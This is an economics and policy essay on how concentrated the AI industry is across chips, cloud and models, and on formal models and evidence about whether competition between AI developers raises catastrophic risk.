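Sacks had already raised two of the main objections in August 2026, when he called Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune reports that he predicted long waits for approval and accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily meet. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones. Anthropic's June framework supports him, because it would apply only to developers that exceed 10²⁵ calculations in training and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those terms would normally exempt the start-up that Sacks described in November, which only adapts a large downloadable model, regardless of what Anthropic's lobbyists have asked for since.

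The thresholds help a company less as it grows into a serious rival. The $50 million compliance cost in the earlier example would still take 10% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier developer. His better argument is that safety can justify some advantage for large companies.

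Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators know too little. He says that under fixed safety rules, even a company's own voluntary ones, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while the rules miss some of the biggest risks. The FRONTIER Act's supporters would leave the technical work to specialists. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for using the industry's expertise while the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria and steps in only for imminent catastrophes. Fathom, another supporter, likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed. Officials would need to know less under this system, but they would still have to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and the clearest evidence that a verifier was bad might come from a catastrophe it had failed to predict.

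Sacks also warned that China would not accept the same limits. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, though those rules do not slow the development of powerful models. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules, share chips and chip-making equipment, and deny both to adversaries. This could preserve a lead long enough to allow time for some testing, but only while the export controls worked. Even if China did nothing, American safety law could still prevent accidents at American companies. But it could not stop criminals from using Chinese models, which would become more capable relative to American ones the longer the tests took.

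## Is the AI industry heading for monopoly?

Narechania and Sitaraman expect one or a few companies to dominate many AI markets, while Goldstein and Salib expect several developers to keep competing. Figures from 2026 show near-monopolies in parts of chip-making and moderate concentration in cloud computing. How concentrated the market for models appears depends on what one counts.

### Concentration by layer

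The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in this example.

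US antitrust agencies treat a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated; until 2023 the threshold was 2,500. They use it mainly to screen mergers, and a score of 3,000 is not itself illegal. Above the threshold, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is harmful. A merger of the two smallest firms in the example would add 400.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026.

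| Layer | What the index counts | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models released by each developer in 2025 | about 490 |
| Models | Usage on one platform, OpenRouter | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue; the top three firms have 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Market shares; the top three firms have 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market shares; three firms have the whole market | 4,174 |
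| Advanced chip packaging | Market shares; TSMC has 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Market shares; ASML has 100% | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips themselves, but Nvidia has about 86% of the market, which alone would contribute 7,400 points. Nvidia's share might be somewhat lower if the market included chips that companies design for their own use. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and three quarters of that comes from its own chips. Those chips therefore provide nearly a fifth of the total, which leaves at most 81% for Nvidia. The index would still be far above 1,800.

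The markets for chips and chip-making equipment, then, are already largely monopolies. Akimitsu concludes that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers of the industry because they are under foreign or state control, and that governments will have to use export controls and industrial policy. This is too strong for some of those layers. Nvidia is American, and the European Commission could act against ASML if it abused its position, although no court could create a second maker of ASML's machines.

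Losing access to what such suppliers sell is often a greater danger than paying a high price for it. If a material makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1%, but the chip can't be made without the material. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024.

### Counting models, money and computers

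The index of 490 for model developers is equivalent to about 20 firms of equal size, but it counts a model with a billion users the same as a model with none. Suppose ten developers each release two models in a year, and one of them earns 70% of the revenue while the other nine split the rest equally. The index would be 1,000 if calculated from releases and 5,000 if calculated from revenue.

Usage is a better guide, but OpenRouter is an unusual place to measure it. The platform lets customers send requests to many companies' models through one connection, so it probably attracts people who like to switch between models. Its data also leave out ChatGPT use and direct purchases from Anthropic. Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Yet *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that every dedicated developer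 other than Anthropic and OpenAI, including the Chinese ones, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured.

You and Bye put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. They cite estimates of $175 billion to nearly $200 billion for all generative AI. If the total was $200 billion, Anthropic had 32.5% and OpenAI 20%, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 1,460 or more before counting other firms. If it was $175 billion, the minimum is 1,900. If the market includes only dedicated AI developers, which excludes Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly all of it. These figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's share because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its cut.

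In an April 2026 companion paper to Besanson and Celani's neutral inference proposal, Besanson gives Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20% of business use of models through developers' programming interfaces. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the computing power of the five best-equipped developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google and Meta are rougher, at about half of what each parent company owned. These sources give the following range for the model layer.

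| What is counted | Index |
|---|---|
| Model releases | about 490 |
| Usage on OpenRouter | about 1,150 |
| Revenue, all generative AI | at least 1,460 to 1,900 |
| Business use through programming interfaces | at least 2,050 |
| Computing power, five developers only | about 2,300 |
| Revenue, dedicated developers only | about 5,300 |

Most measures that reflect money or computing power are near or above the US threshold, but none shows a monopoly, and the leader has changed. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) reported that OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's products built on them, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023. Google had 7%, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. Three years later, Anthropic led with about a third. The surveys define the market differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a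 large shift.

### The natural monopoly test

The test is whether one firm would have lower total costs than two. Suppose training a model costs F and each of Q uses costs c. One firm spends F + cQ. Two firms that each train a model and split the customers together spend 2F + cQ. If the cost per use stays the same, one firm spends less, by the cost of one training run.

Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, but by their own figures it meets the strict test, which is whether one firm can serve the market at a lower total cost than two. If training a model costs $1 billion and answering users costs $5 billion, one firm spends $6 billion, while two firms sharing the same users spend $7 billion between them. Most films and computer games would also meet this test, since making a second one costs more than copying the first. The test assumes that the two firms' products are identical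 and that competition doesn't improve them, neither of which is true of AI models.

A more useful question is how many firms can recover their training costs. If the industry earns $8 billion a year above the cost of serving customers, and each developer must spend $1 billion a year on training to stay competitive, at most eight developers can break even. If a price war cuts the $8 billion to $2 billion, at most two can. If the models were perfect substitutes, competition would push prices down to the cost of serving customers, and no developer would recover any of its training costs until its rivals had left the market.

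The argument Vipra and Korinek presented in April 2024 rests on these fixed costs. At the time, the most expensive known model, Google's Gemini, had cost an estimated $630 million to train, and spending on computing for the largest models was roughly tripling each year. The same model could also serve many industries. They therefore expected a few companies to share the market for frontier models, with intense competition among weaker ones. They also noted that the leaders did not yet have much market power, since OpenAI and Google were charging prices that barely covered the cost of running their models.

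### Cheaper followers, costlier leaders

Since then, costs have moved in both directions. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* stresses that followers can catch up cheaply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and argues that downloadable models are turning foundation models into a commodity. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes the cost of matching the previous frontier as falling from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions.

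The same paper projects that the cost of a new frontier model will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites lower estimates for 2026, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but also 3.5-fold annual growth in costs since 2020.

Revenue has grown even faster. A $1.5 billion training run is about 1.4% of the $105 billion a year in revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning by August 2026. In 2025, GPT-5's training cost was nearly 8% of OpenAI's revenue alone. By this measure, the market can support more developers than before. But a final training run is a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that is for serving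 customers, but a newcomer would have to match the research as well as the final training run.

The likely result is close to the two-tier market that Vipra and Korinek expected. *Memory Scarcity* compares it to the car industry, with a few luxury AI models for difficult work and cheap open models for routine coding and drafting. The cheap models would limit what a frontier monopolist could charge. If an open model does a job for $1 and the frontier model's better work is worth $3 more to the customer, the monopolist can charge at most $4. The open model does not limit the price of jobs it cannot do.

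AI-assisted research could let the leading AI developer extend its lead. Vipra and Korinek warned in a footnote that a developer whose model could improve itself might leave its competitors ever further behind and become a large monopoly. If a leader is six months ahead and its better AI lets it do research 50% faster than its nearest rival, after a year it will have made 18 months of progress at the rival's pace, and its lead will have grown to 12 months. If the rival could use equally good AI, the lead would still be six months. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether it sells access to its best models or keeps them to itself. Anthropic gave only a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It did so for security reasons, but the effect on a rival without access would be the same if the reasons were commercial.

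User data could have a similar effect. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model the feedback loop between users and data that Narechania and Sitaraman fear. In their model, competition among equals is stable while old data loses its value quickly. Once companies learn from new data faster than old data decays, a small lead grows until one firm takes the market. Leaders keep spending because customers care how an AI model compares with its rivals, so a developer that pauses soon loses the value of what it has built. Anthropic's rise from far behind suggests that the industry has not yet reached the point where a small lead becomes a monopoly.

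Concentration is growing most clearly in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and chip shortages may well prevent it. But if two companies did have most of the chips needed to improve downloadable models, those models would do little for competition at the frontier.

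### How power spreads between layers

A company that dominates one layer can use its position to weaken competitors in the next, which economists call vertical foreclosure. Cumulus, the cloud company in the earlier example, did this by raising a rival's bill. Besanson's model shows when an AI developer would give rivals worse service instead.

In the model, a single developer supplies AI to many independent applications and also runs one of its own. The developer first sets an access fee and chooses the quality of service each application gets. The independents then decide whether to enter, how much to invest in their products and what to charge. Customers choose among the applications on quality and price. An application's quality is a weighted average of the AI service it receives and its owner's own work, with a weight of α on the AI service. The developer's own application gets better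 service than its rivals if and only if:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side measures the profit from customers won over by a wider quality gap, where m is the developer's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the access fees lost because fewer rivals remain, where p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, η is how strongly entry responds to service quality, and q is the quality that rivals get.

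Suppose that slightly slowing the service rivals receive would move 100,000 customers to the developer's own application, each worth $200 a year in profit. The developer would gain $20 million a year. If rivals pay $150 million a year in access fees and 10% of that business leaves, the developer loses $15 million, so degrading the service is still profitable. If 20% leaves, it loses $30 million, more than it gains. A higher access fee also helps protect rivals from worse service, because the developer loses more when one leaves. A government that capped the fee without regulating service quality could therefore make rivals' service worse.

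Besanson draws six predictions that data could contradict:

- The service gap is larger where a developer competes with its customers in more product areas.
- AI assistants steer users towards their owners' services more when outsiders find the steering harder to detect.
- The gap widens after customers have become locked in.
- The losses are greatest in applications that depend most on the quality of the AI.
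- Where a developer restricts its best model, customers fall into two distinct groups by the capability they can use.
- Gaps caused by restricted access last longer than gaps in speed or reliability.

No public data systematically measured the service gaps when the paper came out. Besanson offers estimates for individual companies as illustrations, but they deserve little weight. Besanson puts Google's gap at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the paper's formula cannot produce a gap above about 0.08 with the inputs listed for Google.

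The assumption of a single supplier matters more. With several good suppliers, a rival application that gets poor service can switch to another developer's model and keep its customers, so the first developer loses the fee and gains nothing. Besanson defends the assumption by arguing that many businesses build their products around one model, but accepts that software for switching between models weakens it. Besanson's economic model therefore fits a locked-in customer better than the market as a whole.

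Microsoft's experience also suggests that power in one market does not automatically spread to another. The company has about 70% of the desktop operating system market and 450 million paid business users of its office software. Yet its Copilot assistant's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, according to figures Besanson cites. In March, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to Copilot as an alternative to OpenAI's models.

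### Rivals that own, supply and sell for each other

Market shares are calculated as if companies were independent, but many leading AI companies have financial ties. Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's share offering, according to an amended November 2026 filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake carries voting rights. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

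A stake in a rival weakens the incentive to compete with it. If Google wins a customer who was worth $100 in profit to Anthropic, Google's share of Anthropic's profit falls by $13.70. Economists can adjust the concentration index for this by adding the product of the two firms' market shares and the size of the stake. With Anthropic at 32% of business use and Google at 20%, Google's stake adds 88 points, whereas a full merger would add 1,280. Considered as shareholdings alone, these ties make the model market only slightly more concentrated than it looks.

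The commercial ties may matter more. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies also supply Anthropic's computing power and sell competing models. Anthropic warned in its filing that they can see its prices and contract terms, which could influence how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they sell its products.

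Ownership gives them some reason not to use that power. Amazon's stake was worth at least $135 billion at the bottom of the offering's price range, and it would lose much of that by driving Anthropic out of business. Anthropic is also a large customer, with $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A small developer that competes with Anthropic and rents computing from Amazon has neither protection. It is in much the same position as Larch, except that its supplier also profits if Anthropic wins.

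### What would settle the question

The most informative evidence on whether AI models are heading for monopoly would be how long the nearest rival takes to match each new leading model. If that delay grew over several generations, and the leader could raise its price for the same quality of work without losing many customers, the antimonopoly writers would be right about models as well as chips. If rivals kept catching up within a year or so and prices kept falling, Goldstein and Salib would be right, even if two companies took most of the revenue. Price comparisons would have to account for the cost of computing, since the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. A concentration index is not enough on its own, because it can rise when the best company is winning customers and stay low while a leader holds back a much better model.

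The comparison would also have to cover models that developers use only internally, because a leader could use one to speed up its research long before selling it. Customers cannot test those models, but evaluators with the kind of access Amodei has proposed could, and they might be the first outsiders to know that one developer had moved well ahead of the others.

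## Does more competition make AI less safe?

If Goldstein and Salib are right that several developers will keep competing, customers should get better and cheaper models, but not necessarily safer ones. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk, and let them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts ranked both races between developers or states and concentrated power among the five most severe risks. On average, they saw a 16.6% chance that such races would cause a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion of losses) within five years. They thought practical safeguards could bring the risk from racing down to 10% or less, but not the risk from concentrated power. These are opinions about events with no track record, and they support arguments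 both for and against making AI companies compete harder.

Economists and philosophers have built formal models to work out when a race becomes dangerous.

### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

In the best-known model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities decide the outcome:

- **Capability** is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions.
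- **Safety** is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a team's AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- **Enmity** is how bad a team considers a rival's success, compared with a disaster. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. Only the winner's safety matters, because only the winner's AI gets built.

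Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The team in second place can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out what it gets by losing, which is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. It therefore overtakes the leader if

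*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The leader would lose the race if it chose more safety than Δ ÷ *e*, its lead divided by enmity, and it has no reason to choose less. It therefore chooses that level, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win. Winning that way would be worth 0.2 to the follower, the same as it expects from letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.32 it would get by losing. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to about 0.17.

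Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical lead. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ ÷ (*n* + 1). When μ and enmity are both 0.6, the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. Mergers would therefore reduce the risk, and so would lower enmity, since halving it to 0.3 cuts the two-team probability from 67% to 42%.

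Bova and colleagues propose reducing enmity with a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profit. Suppose that the winner must give away half, and that its rivals consider the donations only 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.6 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.375 would without the clause, and a developer with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

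Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. The effect also depends on μ, which is high when skill matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% if μ is 5.

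The model leaves out most of what usually makes companies careful. It has no customers, courts or regulators, each team chooses its precautions only once, and one team wins everything. The commercial AI race has not worked that way so far, since the lead has changed hands and several companies earn large revenues. The model fits better if one breakthrough, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, could decide the race.

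### Are two rivals worse than five?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding competitors increases the danger, but for a different reason. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed.

Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects the arrival of AGI to leave it worse off. In an invented example, the race carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would cost every firm $100 billion, whether or not it took part. A firm that stays out expects to lose $20 billion. A firm that joins also has a one-in-five chance of a $50 billion prize if there is no catastrophe. That chance is worth $8 billion, so the firm expects to lose only $12 billion. Every firm therefore joins, although all would be better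 off if nobody raced. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests that this may explain why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology, since common rules would protect the firms from each other.

The model also complicates the case for cheaper computing. In it, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. This makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Opening the cloud to newcomers would do nearly the opposite, because it would add both firms and resources.

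*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but the least restricted system determines the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. That risk is lowest with one developer and highest with two. With three or more, the risk is lower than with two because each developer has a smaller chance of winning, and loosening its restrictions slightly does less to improve that chance.

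This result depends on how much developers value winning. In Polborn's formula, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)π ÷ [*N*(*N* + π)],

where *N* is the number of developers and π is the value of winning relative to the cost of a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, the pressure is 0.024 with two developers and 0.016 with five. If π is 10, it rises from 0.42 with two to 0.53 with five. Two are worse than three only if π is below 1. That is plausible if the catastrophe would kill everyone, including the developers. But if a company risks a $100 billion accident for a trillion-dollar market, adding competitors could well make it more reckless.

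### When rivals would choose to slow down

In most of these models, firms choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms are "pacing" if they advance together with safety research and "racing" if they both go at full speed.

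Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 12%, and safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by half of 8 points, or 4 points a year. A firm that slows to the speed of safety research while its rival races gives up half of 20 points, or 10 points a year. If the yearly risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities:

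- **Risk below 4% a year.** The firms will not pace indefinitely, because each would earn more by racing.
- **Risk between 4% and 10%.** Either pacing or racing can last. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down if the other intends to keep racing.
- **Risk above 10%.** Pacing can last but permanent racing cannot, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

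An agreement between rivals is most useful in the middle range, where each firm needs assurance about the other. Below 4%, the firms would not want an agreement that slowed them down, so the public would need a law if it wanted a slowdown.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that whether two firms race to disaster can depend on how confident they are in each other's rationality. In its model, either firm can stop for good, and disaster is certain if neither ever does. With too little confidence, the firms always race to disaster. With a moderate amount, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with a lot, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

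Secrecy makes pacing harder. If outsiders cannot see a model until its release, a firm can race undetected during the delay before release. With a one-year delay, it would build a lead equal to six months of full-speed development before its rival could respond. Secrecy matters less when the yearly risk is higher. In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 10% a year, pacing can survive a delay of more than nine years when the risk is 7%, but only about 17 months when it is 4.5%. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants could shorten the delay, and would help most when the danger is barely large enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

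Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, with μ and enmity both at 0.6, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster if they know everyone's capabilities and 50% if they know nobody's, including their own. A team that knows how close its rival is can tell whether cutting corners would win the race. But because the teams choose only once, they cannot use this information to hold each other to a promise. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is closer to today's industry, in which companies release models every few months and can respond to their competitors.

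### How much difference would a common rule make?

Gan tries to estimate how much each cause of the race contributes. In Gan's model, three AI labs compete during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human scientists. One lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

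Gan calculates how large a cut in cumulative risk would persuade the three labs to accept one more month of delay. If a common rule slowed them all equally, a cut of 0.25% would make up for earning their profits later. A lab that slows down alone bears the whole cost of its delay but reduces only its third of the industry's risk, so it needs a cut three times as large, or 0.75%. The fear of losing the prize adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Removing these forces separately and then together gives the following results.

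| | Cut in risk needed for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| **Prize race, but each lab counts the risk it adds in full** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| **No advantage in arriving early** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 6% under the rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of this gap in risk if that change comes first, but only 39% if the labs already count in full the risk they add. The average of the two shares is 65%, which falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

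Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that having more labs raises the risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. They differ more over what one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one company credibly promises to go slower, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's model, if only one lab adopts the research share set by the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the one the rule would achieve if it covered every lab.

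Gan suggests that competition policy treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. A common rule would shift computing from research to customers, who would get more service from existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall, and Gan does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would choose the same pace as under the common rule without any limit on their research. In practice, labs would keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published.

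The exact figures deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan also set the strength of the prize race so that the three labs would spend half their computing on research, which makes the importance of that race partly an assumption.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like the firms in these models. In the experiment, 338 participants played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback for a participant who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.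 A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The main predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that participants responded to their opponents. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

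The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so being behind raised them. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and their opponent had chosen Safe, the estimates imply that being ahead slightly increased the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe again.

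The experiment is also weak evidence about companies. Every participant had an opponent, so it cannot show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one. The setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to others. And a company has months to decide, and its staff, investors and customers may object. The tendency to copy an opponent is the result most likely to apply to companies, because it fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm's behaviour depends on what it expects from the other.

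### Car inspections and hospitals

Other industries provide evidence from real markets. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted a pass, and the extra pollution mostly harmed other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* notes that this kind of misconduct is especially likely where firms cannot compete freely on price, because leniency is another way to attract business.

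Competition between English hospitals had a better result. In 2006 the National Health Service began requiring that patients have a choice of five hospitals. Hospitals now received a fixed price for each treatment instead of bargaining with local health agencies over price and quantity, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals before and after the change. Where patients had more hospitals to choose from, they became less likely to die and went home sooner, at no extra cost.

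An earlier reform of the same health service, in the 1990s, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hospitals competed for contracts from the agencies that paid for care. *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, measured quality by death rates after heart attacks and found that more competition appeared to make care worse. Propper worked on both studies, so differences in the researchers' outlooks are unlikely to explain the contradiction.

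As with biased AI products, competition seems to help when a flaw harms the buyer and the buyer can detect it. The two hospital reforms suggest a further condition, that sellers cannot win by offering a lower price for worse quality. These conditions roughly held for hospital patients after 2006. In the 1990s, agencies bargained over price, and patients, rather than the agencies, suffered from bad care. Drivers could recognise lenient garages but preferred them.

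By this test, competition should make AI models better at protecting a customer's files and at avoiding errors the customer will notice. It should do little to stop a model from helping someone attack a hospital's computers, and it could weaken safeguards against such misuse if they annoy paying customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a precedent from finance. Trading firms adopted high-speed algorithms before markets had adequate circuit breakers, and this contributed to sudden crashes.

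The emissions study also supports Anthropic's worry that developers would shop for lenient evaluators, because a developer choosing a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position as a driver choosing a garage.

### When the customer is an advertiser

Stucke and Ezrachi's idea of toxic competition applies most clearly to privacy. Users of a free service would lose privacy, but advertisers provide the revenue. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* cites an estimate from Britain's competition authority that publishers who give up targeted advertising earn around 70% less if their competitors keep it. A website that would make $10 million a year by tracking its readers would make about $3 million without tracking them. Adding more websites would give each one more reason to track people.

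AI makes tracking and persuasion more profitable. Meta's AI tools increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%, and the share of advertising that led to a sale or other response rose by 7%. If chatbots come to depend on advertising, their developers will have similar reasons to learn about users and keep them talking. A new competitor with the same business model would give them more reason to do both.

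As a remedy, the Institute for New Economic Thinking proposes a privacy law that applies to every company. Services would need a user's permission for targeted advertising, and the law would ban designs that trick people into giving it. After that, companies might well compete to protect privacy. When Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them, most said no, which suggests that many people want privacy when it is easy to choose.

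### What developers have done under pressure

AI companies have sometimes weakened their safety commitments and named competitors as the reason. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The rule still lets the least careful developer influence OpenAI's safety requirements, much as the most reckless player sets the standard in Polborn's model.

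Anthropic went further in early 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on. His explanation fits the theoretical models of competition, but a company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for other reasons could say the same. Seven months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for everyone to slow down.

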